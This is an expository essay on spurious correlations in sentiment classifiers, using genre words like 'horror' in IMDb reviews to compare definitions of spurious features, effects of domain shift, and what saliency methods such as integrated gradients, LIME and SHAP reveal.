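In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculated how much linear regression relies on a spurious feature when only the core features determine the label. They measured this reliance by swapping the core part of an input for an unrelated one, for example by replacing a boat on a blue background with a truck, and checking whether the output still leaned towards "boat". The reliance was zero on average without a penalty and generally positive with one. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on test data from the same source falls in a range where reliance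 is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for the best test score therefore leaves the model with some reliance on the spurious feature.

The zero weight in the causal setting also depends on using least squares. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples in which one feature gave the label exactly, so the model could have ignored all the others. A second feature, the shortcut, was ten times larger but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 features were noise. The model got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

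The shortcut was so large that a small weight on it was enough to classify about 900 of the training examples. The model then used the noise features to memorize the exceptions. Puli and colleagues trace this to how logistic regression behaves when it can separate the two classes completely. Further training pushes it towards the solution with the smallest overall weights that keeps every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary, and here that solution favored the shortcut.

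A bag-of-words classifier with 1,707 reviews and many thousands of words can easily memorize exceptions in the same way. The comparison is limited, since "horror" isn't ten times larger than "excellent" in any obvious sense, and few reviews contain a feature that determines the verdict exactly. But it means that genre words could still get nonzero weight even if every review contained an unmistakable opinion.

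### When the link between genre and verdict changes

The weight on "horror" was right for data in which 65% of the reviews of horror films were negative, but it is wrong for a collection of acclaimed horror films where only 20% of the reviews are negative. If a review in that collection contains "horror" and no other clue, the classifier still gives a 61% probability of a negative verdict and labels it negative. Its accuracy on such reviews falls from 61% to 20%. A review that also contains the strong word of praise keeps its positive label, but the classifier puts the chance of a negative verdict at 21% when the true figure is about 4%. The weight does the most harm on reviews whose opinion is hard to read, where it used to help.

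The linear model in the causal setting shows how large the change must be before the genre weight does more harm than good. The following errors are for $s$ = 1.5, with the weights fixed at their training values and the spread of the genre feature unchanged:

| Link between genre and opinion in the test data | Error with opinion and genre | Error with opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.75 | 1.86 |
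| Absent | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Reversed | 2.25 | 1.86 |

The model with both features keeps its advantage until the link has lost about 43% of its strength, so a mild change in the data doesn't make the genre weight a mistake.

Veitch and colleagues assume that a reviewer's opinion influences the words in every collection of reviews, while the association between genre and rating can vary with who writes the reviews and which films the collection includes. Feder and colleagues give a medical example of an association that changes. A classifier learns to predict diagnoses from the records of several hospitals. Some of these hospitals see more cases of a disease and also format their notes differently, so the classifier gives weight to formatting marks. At a new hospital those marks no longer indicate the disease, and accuracy falls.

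The weight of "horror" seldom matters in reviews of kitchen appliances because the word hardly ever occurs in them, and if somebody calls a toaster "a horror to clean", the negative weight happens to help. More common words could do more harm. "Minutes" was among the strongest negative words in the IMDb sample, but in a toaster review it may only refer to how long the toast takes. Kaushik and colleagues also point out that some associations still hold in new data. A link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may be useless for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

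A support vector machine trained only on IMDb reviews classified 87.8% of IMDb test reviews correctly, and 79.9% of Yelp reviews. Confounded words may account for some of the difference, but so may ordinary differences in vocabulary. Restaurant reviewers complain about stale bread and rude waiters, and a classifier learns little about either from film reviews.

Evidence from other kinds of data gives less support for dropping features like genre. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on subjects such as income, voting and diabetes. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome, then tested models on the population that supplied the training data and on a different one. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature predicted better than models restricted to the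 causal ones in both populations.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of these datasets and found that many of the non-causal features had kept nearly the same relation to the outcome in the new population, while some of the supposedly causal ones had not. In their simulation, the model with all features performed better as long as the non-causal features kept their relation to the target, and worse when that relation changed sign. This agrees with the linear model and makes Nastl and Hardt's result less surprising, but it doesn't show how often relations in text data change that much.

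With a few labeled reviews from the new source, one can check whether to keep the genre weight. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for linear regression, with plenty of training data and only a small labeled sample from the new source. It proves that the number of new examples needed to pick the better of two models is inversely proportional to the gap between their errors, so a gap one tenth as large takes about ten times as many examples to detect. For a collection of acclaimed horror films, where the link has reversed, a small sample might be enough. For next year's IMDb reviews, where genre may matter slightly less than it did, the sample would have to be much larger, and the choice would make little difference to accuracy.

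## Which predictive words count as genuine evidence?

New labeled reviews can show whether giving "horror" weight makes a classifier more accurate, but not whether the word is a reason for the label. Researchers usually call a predictive word "spurious" if it isn't a reason, but they disagree about what counts as a reason.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how machine-learning researchers use the term "spurious correlation". In a first round of 65 papers, they found very few that relied on a formal causal definition, such as Kaushik and colleagues' test of whether an association comes from confounding. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm. Whether "horror" counts as spurious depends on which of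 these criteria is applied. The word is irrelevant to what a reviewer thought of the film, but it harms hardly anyone and may well predict next year's ratings. A person guessing a rating from a plot summary might use it too.

More exact definitions disagree as well. The words "horror", "excellent" and "not" bring out the differences.

### A determining factor

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* has human readers judge whether a word would determine the label, all else being equal. By that test, "excellent" is genuine evidence and "horror" is spurious.

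Two annotators sorted high-weight words this way and agreed on about 96% of them, differing mainly over slang and abbreviations. Sullivan and colleagues found much lower agreement when people marked their reasons in whole reviews. But the 96% includes agreement by chance, and the task was easier because the annotators judged words and never had to decide whether a particular use of "masterpiece" was sarcastic.

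It is hard to tell whether "not" counts as genuine evidence without seeing its sentence. Removing it from "this film is not good" makes the verdict positive, and removing it from "this film is not bad" makes the verdict negative. The word can therefore determine a label without favoring either one. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, find this kind of definition of genuine evidence appealing but somewhat subjective. They also note that genuine evidence such as "amazing" can mislead a classifier in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

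### No word on its own

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take that point much further. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word $x_i$

$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5$$

They hold that understanding language is a problem of this kind, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for "excellent". Their own example is "amazing". A competent speaker knows the word can appear in a negative review and wouldn't judge the review by that word alone.

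They don't deny that "amazing" helps classify film reviews accurately, but someone testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment has to control for it. In this sense, a word is spurious if it lets a machine find the answer without understanding the sentence.

One can check a dataset for such words by counting. If a word occurs in $n$ reviews and a share $\hat p$ of them have a given label, the test statistic is

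$$z=\frac{\hat p-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

A large $z$ means that chance is unlikely to explain a word's association with a label. In the worked example with 10,000 reviews, 61% of the 780 reviews containing "horror" are negative, which gives a $z$ of 6.2. This is well above the threshold of about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the size of one that Gardner and colleagues tested. In the smaller sample of 1,707 reviews, only 133 contain the word, and the same 61% gives a $z$ of 2.5, which is below the threshold. The result therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the association. If a dataset has any bias, more of its words will exceed the threshold as it grows.

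Gardner and colleagues model the bias as selection. Someone draws reviews from a perfectly balanced pool and, when a word appears with the disfavored label, discards the review with probability $r$ and draws another. The favored label's share among reviews with that word is then $1/(2-r)$. For 61% of the reviews containing "horror" to be negative, about 36% of the positive ones would have to be discarded. The model is a reasonable approximation for datasets in which hired workers write the texts and fall into habits. On IMDb, however, "excellent" leans positive without any such selection, because people mostly use the word for films they like.

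Schwartz and Stanovsky use four short texts to show that the argument also rules out too much evidence. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, so no word is informative by itself. A classifier can still memorize "very good" as positive and then misread "not very good". By the same reasoning, "very good" is spurious too, and so is any longer phrase whose meaning the context could change. But if every combination of words were equally common under both labels, a classifier would have nothing left to learn. Gardner and colleagues themselves exempt some word pairs in a grammar task that almost always determine the answer.

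### Changing the genre and nothing else

Veitch and colleagues set a condition for the classifier rather than for individual words. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't influence the prediction, such as genre, and let $X(z)$ be the review as it would have read if the genre had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to genre if, for every pair of genres $z$ and $z'$,

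$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

If the reviewer had seen an equally good western and written the same review with "western" in place of "horror", the classifier would have to give the same output. It may rely on "excellent" and "not", provided that genre doesn't affect how reviewers use them.

Genre influences some opinion words. "Scary" is praise for a horror film but usually a complaint about a film for small children. An invariant classifier cannot use language that depends on both genre and verdict. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that this holds even if such language is useful in every collection of reviews.

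An invariant classifier can label different shares of reviews positive in different genres. If people like fewer horror films, their reviews of horror films will contain more complaints, and the classifier will label more of those reviews negative. But when the verdict influences the words, as on IMDb, the classifier's outputs for positive reviews must have the same distribution for horror films as for other films, and so must its outputs for negative reviews.

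The definition applies only after someone has decided that genre shouldn't matter. Veitch and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst and write that using genre to predict sentiment "may or may not be reasonable", depending on the application.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

The demand that words be uninformative and the demand that classifiers be invariant sound alike, but neither implies the other. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a tiny invented language for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food, continues with a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 controls how often each food goes with each sentiment:

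| Food | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, then 60% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" predicts the label, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. "Horror" also predicts the label without affecting the sentiment.

Words can also be uninformative individually even though the label depends on them. Suppose a share $\beta_+$ of positive sentences are like "was delicious" and the rest are like "wasn't disappointing". A share $\beta_-$ of negative sentences are like "was disappointing" and the rest are like "wasn't delicious". If both shares are 0.9, "delicious" is strongly associated with positive sentences, while "wasn't" is equally common under both labels. If both shares are 0.5, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself,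 yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. This second case requires people to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious".

The two demands can conflict when both are applied to a classifier's output. A classifier that read every verdict correctly would be invariant to genre, and it would label 477 of the 780 reviews with "horror" negative, because that many reviewers disliked the film. To make "horror" uninformative about its output, it would have to label half of the 780 positive and so mislabel 87 negative reviews.

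Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. This includes "horror" but not "excellent". Counting is enough to find the predictive words, but judging which changes would affect the label requires knowledge of the language and the task. These two conditions don't distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", although only "delicious" expresses a liking for anything.

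### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, have a separate category for words like "not". Let $w$ be the word, $c$ the rest of the text and $Y$ the text's actual label. $Y_w$ is the label that the text would have with $w$ in place, and $Y_{\text{other}}$ is the label that it would have with a different word there. The probability of necessity is

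$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y_{\text{other}}\neq y \mid w\text{ present},\;c,\;Y=y\big)$$

This starts from a text that contains the word and has label $y$. It is the probability that the label would change if a random word that fits the context took its place. The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that has neither the word nor the label, and is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label:

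$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y_w=y \mid w\text{ absent},\;c,\;Y\neq y\big)$$

Both depend on the rest of the text, so averaging each over contexts gives a single value for the word. A word's spuriousness is 1 minus its average PS.

By this measure "not" and a director's name are both highly spurious, but a classifier should ignore only the director's name, which has low necessity and low sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Replacing it with "very" or "quite" in "this film is not good" makes the sentence positive, whereas adding a "not" to a long favorable review rarely makes the review negative. Even an ideal reader has to notice the word. A classifier goes wrong only if it ignores what "not" combines with, for example by labeling every review that contains it negative.

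"Excellent" fits this scheme less well. In the one-line review "An excellent horror film", most replacements would remove the praise, so the word's necessity is high. The longer review at the start also calls the cast "superb" and mentions a second viewing, so it would probably stay positive whatever replaced "excellent". The word's necessity is close to zero in that review, as it is for "horror". But a reader would still cite "excellent" as a reason, because a review can give several reasons without depending on any one of them.

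Joshi and colleagues see a related difficulty with sufficiency. Context can alter the effect of any word, so every word would count as spurious under a strict reading. They suggest treating words with high sufficiency as non-spurious in practice. Context can also make an irrelevant word matter, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Estimating either probability properly requires people to read and relabel the altered texts.

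| Test | "horror" | "not" | "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would one expect it to determine the label? | No | Yes, in either direction | Yes |
| Is it uninformative by itself? | No | Depends on the dataset | No |
| May a classifier that is invariant to genre use it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it predict the label although changing it has no effect? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it necessary or sufficient? | Neither | Often necessary, rarely sufficient | Necessary if there is little other praise |

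### The case for using genre

All of these tests count against "horror", but a Bayesian can object that they shouldn't. Bayesian reasoning updates a probability using all available information, and a film's genre is information about its rating. In the worked example, a classifier that ignores "horror" classifies fewer reviews correctly and gains nothing in return, as long as the data stay the same.

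"Excellent" may work the same way as "horror". A classifier learns its weight from the same kind of association, and people sometimes use the word sarcastically or about something other than the film. If an imperfect association with the verdict is good enough for "excellent", it may be good enough for "horror" too. Appealing to causes doesn't settle the matter either. If producers spend less on horror films and the films are worse as a result, then genre is a clue to something that does disappoint viewers.

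People also constantly rely on background knowledge to interpret language. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of assuming that people are happy when they receive a gift. The assumption is sometimes false, but they consider the ability to fall back on it central to understanding language. They oppose removing all such associations from training data, but make an exception for social stereotypes because these cause harm.

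The Bayesian is right if the task is to guess a star rating, which is what an IMDb label records. One reply is that sentiment classification is meant to find out what this reviewer said about the film. On that view "horror" contributes nothing, because a reviewer can name the genre without saying whether the film was good.

Suppose two reviewers use the same word of faint praise, which is 1.4 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and only one of them mentions "horror". Under the worked example's assumptions, the review with "horror" has a 53% probability of being negative, and the other has a 41% probability. A classifier that follows these figures labels the first review negative and the second positive. These labels are defensible as guesses about the ratings, but they misrepresent what the reviewers said, because both expressed the same opinion.

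The difference also matters to someone who uses the labels to study how audiences receive horror films. If 61% of the unclear reviews with "horror" are negative but the classifier labels all of them negative, the study will exaggerate how much people dislike the genre.

The reply is harder to apply to reviews that express no clear opinion. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested RoBERTa-large, a neural language model further trained on sentiment, on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models that can abstain or ask for more information. If the question is what the reviewer said, abstaining is appropriate here, but a classifier with only two labels has to guess.

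Readers also need genre to understand some opinions. "I couldn't sleep for a week" is praise in a review of a horror film but a complaint in a review of a mattress. The genre changes what the sentence means without counting for or against the film. Sarcasm is a harder case, because "a real masterpiece" is more likely to be sarcastic in a genre with many bad films, so a careful reader might let the genre's reputation influence the interpretation a little. The reply therefore can't exclude base rates completely. It allows readers to use them to interpret ambiguous wording, but not to override clear wording or infer an opinion that the reviewer never gave.

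### Statistics in court

Legal philosophers have a similar dispute about when a statistic justifies a verdict. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts with two versions of a case in which a bus has caused harm. In one, an eyewitness who is 70% reliable identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will base a finding on the witness but typically not on the market share, although the probability of error is the same.

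They explain the difference by a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. Sensitivity also explains an old puzzle about lotteries. Someone with a one-in-a-million ticket doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but does know after checking the numbers in a newspaper, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves the same chance of being wrong.

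"Slow" and "horror" are a comparable pair in film reviews. Suppose that 61% of the reviews that contain "slow" are negative, the same share as for "horror". A reviewer who complains that a film is slow would probably have described it differently if they had enjoyed it, whereas a reviewer who mentions horror would have named the genre anyway. In the worked example, the word appears in 60% of both the positive and the negative reviews of horror films. A classifier that labels a review negative because of "horror" would therefore still have labelled it negative if the reviewer had loved the film.

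When a classifier wrongly guesses from the word "horror" that a review is negative, the error needs no special explanation, because 39% of the reviews with that word are positive. But when a positive review calls the film dull, we look for a reason, such as sarcasm or a weak first half.

Sensitivity gives a principled way to separate "horror" from opinion words without denying that genre predicts ratings. This distinction doesn't imply that a classifier should ignore genre. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistical evidence is often good evidence and that courts make more mistakes without it. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on the basis of knowledge or a more accurate one that convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the more accurate system, and they call the opposite preference a fetish.

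They think courts should distrust statistics mainly because of incentives. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets, and a court would convict anyone who was there based on that figure. A spectator then has no reason to buy a ticket, because the court will convict him either way. This argument hardly applies to film reviewers, who don't write to obtain a label. For someone who wants only the most accurate ratings, the legal comparison is a reason to keep the weight on "horror".

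In the legal debate over sensitivity, Michael Pardo argues that the relevant condition is safety, roughly that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

### "Fit" and "3/10"

Some words predict a label for a good reason that isn't obvious from the word. For a user study, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a classifier on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted complaints, although it sounds like praise. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they tend to mention it when it doesn't. "Problems" predicted praise because of phrases such as "no more problems". "Minutes", a strong negative word in the IMDb sample, also predicted praise, since buyers like products that take "5 minutes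 to install".

Like "not", "fit" is a word that a reader wouldn't cite alone as a reason for a negative label, but would cite as part of a phrase such as "doesn't fit my truck". "Fit" also hints at the label on its own, and this hint depends on the buyer's experience, because a buyer whose part fitted would probably not have mentioned it. "Fit" is therefore not a confounded word like "horror", even though a classifier that counts it against a product will misjudge "perfect fit".

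The example also shows that sensitivity is too broad a test for genuine evidence. If buyers mention fit mainly when something is wrong, a review that never mentions it is slightly more likely to be positive. The omission depends on the buyer's experience, as a complaint about fit does, but nobody could highlight it as a reason in the text.

A score written into a review, such as "3/10", changes with the reviewer's opinion, and almost any reader would cite it as evidence. But IMDb labels come from star ratings, so a reviewer who types "3/10" has practically copied the label into the text. A classifier can then label the review correctly without using anything else in it. The score is excellent evidence for someone who wants to know the verdict, but anyone testing whether a machine can understand a review should remove it.

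Even a score has to be read in context, since "my brother gave it 3/10, but he's wrong" suggests that the reviewer liked the film. A low score also shows how much a reviewer disliked the film but not what they disliked about it. Readers who want to know that still need words like "dull" and "wooden".

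## What does a saliency map mean when it highlights "horror"?

A saliency map, also called a saliency explanation, scores each token in a review to help explain why a classifier called the review negative. Most software displays each score as a color behind the word. The meaning of a highlight on "horror" depends on how the software computed the score.

### How the main methods score a token

A neural classifier first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $S$ be the classifier's score for a label. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $e_i$ shows how quickly the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. One simple measure of influence is the length of this gradient, the gradient norm:

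$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

A length is never negative, so the gradient norm can show that a token matters but not which label it favors. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a score with a sign. This method is called gradient times input:

$$e_i\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays such maps, illustrates the difference with the phrase "a sometimes tedious film". Changing "tedious" to "exciting" flipped the classifier's label to positive. The signed scores changed substantially, but the gradient norms hardly changed. A signed score always refers to one label, so if the map explains "negative", a positive score for "tedious" means that deleting the word should make the classifier less confident that the review is negative.

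Gradients describe only small changes, which is a problem when the output has levelled off. Suppose that a review has a 99.97% probability of being negative. One complaint more or less makes almost no difference to that figure, so every gradient of the probability is close to zero, even for the complaints that made the classifier so certain. Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline input $e'$ and averaging the gradients along a straight line to the real one:

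$$(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The scores then add up to the output for the review minus the output for the baseline.

Other methods need only the classifier's outputs. The most direct one deletes a word and measures the change:

$$S(\text{review})-S(\text{review without word } i)$$

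LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. The weights of this small model are the scores. *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of possible copies grows exponentially with the number of words. A ten-word review has 1,024 possible copies, but a review of ordinary length has far too many to try, so LIME's scores depend partly on which copies it draws.

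SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\big[v(P_R\cup\{i\})-v(P_R)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $P_R$ is the set of words before word $i$ in order $R$, and $v$ is the average output when only the words in a given set are known.

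The methods can disagree even about a simple classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "horror" or "gore", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so the deletion method gives both a score of zero. With missing words treated as absent, the Shapley value gives each word 0.5, because whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

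### A linear example

Such disagreements mostly disappear in a bag-of-words classifier. Take the review "A horror film with excellent acting and a dull ending", and suppose the weights are −0.5 for "horror", 1.8 for "excellent", −1.9 for "dull", and zero for every other word and for the constant. The sum is −0.6, so the classifier gives a 65% probability that the review is negative.

In this classifier the count of a word plays the part of its embedding, and the gradient of the sum is just the word's weight. These are the scores for the sum, where negative numbers favor the label "negative":

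| Method | "horror" | "excellent" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Gradient times input | −0.5 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | −0.5 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| Leaving the word out | −0.5 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| LIME | about −0.5 | about 1.8 | about −1.9 |
| SHAP, baseline of an average review | −0.46 | 1.62 | −1.79 |

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient times input, leaving a word out, and several related methods all give $w_ix_i$ for a linear model with a zero baseline. The gradient norm differs only in dropping the sign, so "excellent" and "dull" look alike.

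SHAP instead compares the review with an average one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP value for a linear model as $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. The table assumes that the average review contains "horror" 0.08 times, "excellent" 0.10 times and "dull" 0.06 times. With this baseline, even an absent word gets a score. A review without "horror" gets 0.04 toward a positive prediction, but a display that colors only the words in the review can't show this.

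Other baselines change the numbers more. If the baseline is the same review with "western" in place of "horror", and "western" has a weight of 0.2, the switch to "horror" accounts for −0.7. The values −0.5 and −0.7 compare "horror" with different alternatives, so neither is the true influence of the word.

A word's score also depends on whether the map explains the sum or the probability. Deleting "dull" lowers the probability of a negative verdict by 43 percentage points, while deleting "excellent" raises it by 27, although their weights are nearly the same size. The sigmoid curve flattens away from 50%, so a further push toward "negative" changes the probability less.

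"Horror" has the faintest color of the three words, about a quarter as strong as that of "dull". But removing it lowers the probability of a negative verdict from 65% to 52%, close to an even guess, because "excellent" and "dull" almost cancel out. A viewer who judged importance by color alone would probably think that "horror" hardly mattered.

### What a viewer can conclude

A saliency map that highlights "horror" shows that the classifier used the word, provided the saliency method describes the classifier correctly. It doesn't show whether the word is evidence that the review is negative, or whether the classifier misunderstood the word.

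The formulas compare a classifier's outputs for different inputs. They don't include the correct label or any information about what a word means, so the methods would produce a map for every review even with a classifier trained on random labels. A highlight on "dull" therefore doesn't show that the word supports a negative verdict either, and people know that it does only because they have read the review.

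A bag-of-words classifier can't misunderstand "horror", because it attaches no meaning to the word. A neural classifier might, but the highlight doesn't show that it did. The word could get the same score whether the classifier treated the genre label as a complaint or had learned that horror films get lower ratings.

Even when a saliency map highlights a word, the classifier may not have used it. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial includes a negative review that discusses an actress. Integrated gradients scored "actress" and "her" as evidence for the negative label, while LIME scored them as weak evidence against it. Replacing them with "actor" and "his" barely changed the prediction. Someone who saw only the integrated gradients map might have concluded from this review that the classifier was sexist.

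Some evidence from images suggests that saliency maps can depend more on the input than on the classifier. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that five methods highlighted a watermark in photographs of cats and dogs almost regardless of whether the classifier had learned to associate it with one of the animals. The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter. Text has no edges, so the result may not apply to it, but it is a reason to check a method before trusting what it highlights.

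To calculate a word's score, SHAP has to fill in the words that aren't yet known. The interventional method ignores any connection between known and unknown words. The observational method takes it into account, so knowing that a review contains "horror" makes "gore" more likely, and "horror" can get a score even if its own weight is zero.

Suppose that a classifier gives "gore" a weight of −1 and "horror" a weight of 0, and that "gore" occurs in 30% of reviews with "horror" but in 4% of all reviews. Interventional SHAP gives "horror" a score of zero. Observational SHAP gives it −0.13, because learning that a review contains "horror" before checking for "gore" lowers the expected output from −0.04 to −0.30, and the score is half of that drop. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in medical data. Their linear model predicted deaths without using body mass index, but observational SHAP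 still gave the index credit because it was correlated with features that the model did use.

Chen and colleagues see a possible use for this. Observational scores can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through other features, even though its developers excluded the attribute itself. But with these scores, a highlight on "horror" means only that the word is related to something the classifier used, and the classifier may not have used the word itself.

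### Faithful and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. For the review scored by the linear model, a map that colors "dull" and "horror" is faithful. A map that colors only "dull ending" is more plausible, since a person would point to that phrase, but it leaves out "horror", which also moved the prediction.

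A faithful map highlights whatever the classifier relies on, even if that is commas. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness shouldn't use people's opinions of an explanation. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need one. The test shouldn't use correct labels either, since an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

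They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system made its predictions.

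Coloring individual words assumes that their contributions are independent. This is exactly true in the linear example but false in a neural classifier that combines "not" with "good", because no set of scores for single words can describe the combination completely. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always be able to find inputs for which a given method fails, so they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

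In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the same two researchers argue that faithfulness isn't enough, because people attribute intentions to whatever produced a highlight. In an experiment from the 1940s, people who watched moving shapes on a screen described them as having emotions and purposes. Highlighted text encourages this even more, since people highlight passages to summarize a text or support a decision. A viewer may therefore take a highlight on "horror" as the classifier's justification for its decision, as though it had considered the film's genre and counted it against the film.

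The companion paper focuses on systems in which a selector picks some words and a predictor sees only those words. Such a system looks faithful by construction, because the predictor can't use anything else. But the selector reads the whole review and can determine the label before selecting any words. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" goes with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate the words people mark as reasons. "Iran" leads the selector to the label "negative", but people would avoid citing "Iran" as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead. This makes it look as if the system merely misread "disappointed", when changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the label.

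The positions of the highlighted words can also reveal the label. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess such systems' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On IMDb reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, against 50% by chance. The predictors could therefore have used the positions, though this doesn't prove that they did.

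Their remedy is to have the classifier decide from the full text first. A selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same decision on their own. These words may not fully explain the decision, but a viewer who takes them as support for it won't be misled. In the linear review, though, "horror" passes this check by itself, because the classifier assigns a text consisting only of "horror" a 62% probability of being negative. The word supports the classifier's decision but isn't a reason to think that the reviewer disliked the film.

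People may also misread a saliency map even when its colors are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked people how important a highlighted word had been to a model, and found that irrelevant properties such as the word's length affected the answers.

### Scoring maps against human rationales

Researchers often judge a map by whether its words look right, despite the warnings about plausibility. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) compared a new method with gradient norms on a negative IMDb review of a Steven Seagal film. They preferred their method because it picked out phrases clearly related to negative sentiment, such as "poor story", while the words with the largest gradient norms looked neutral. But a classifier may rely on neutral words. If this one had learned to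 count Seagal's name against a film, as the classifier in an earlier example did, a map that highlighted his name would have been more accurate, even though it would have looked less plausible.

Their method has a justification besides how its maps look. It discards words with very large gradients, then keeps the remaining words whose gradients point the same way in several networks trained separately on the same data. This should filter out quirks of a single network. But it wouldn't filter out "horror" if all the networks had learned the same association, and a developer may want to find the quirks of the network being examined.

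DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made it possible to measure plausibility and faithfulness side by side. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked rationales, including the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. One group of measures compares a map with the human rationales. Two others measure how the classifier's output changes. If $p(\text{text})$ is the probability of the label that the classifier originally chose, then

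$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\text{review})-p(\text{review without the highlighted words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(\text{review})-p(\text{highlighted words alone})$$

If a saliency map is faithful, deleting the words it highlights should lower the predicted probability (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged (low sufficiency).

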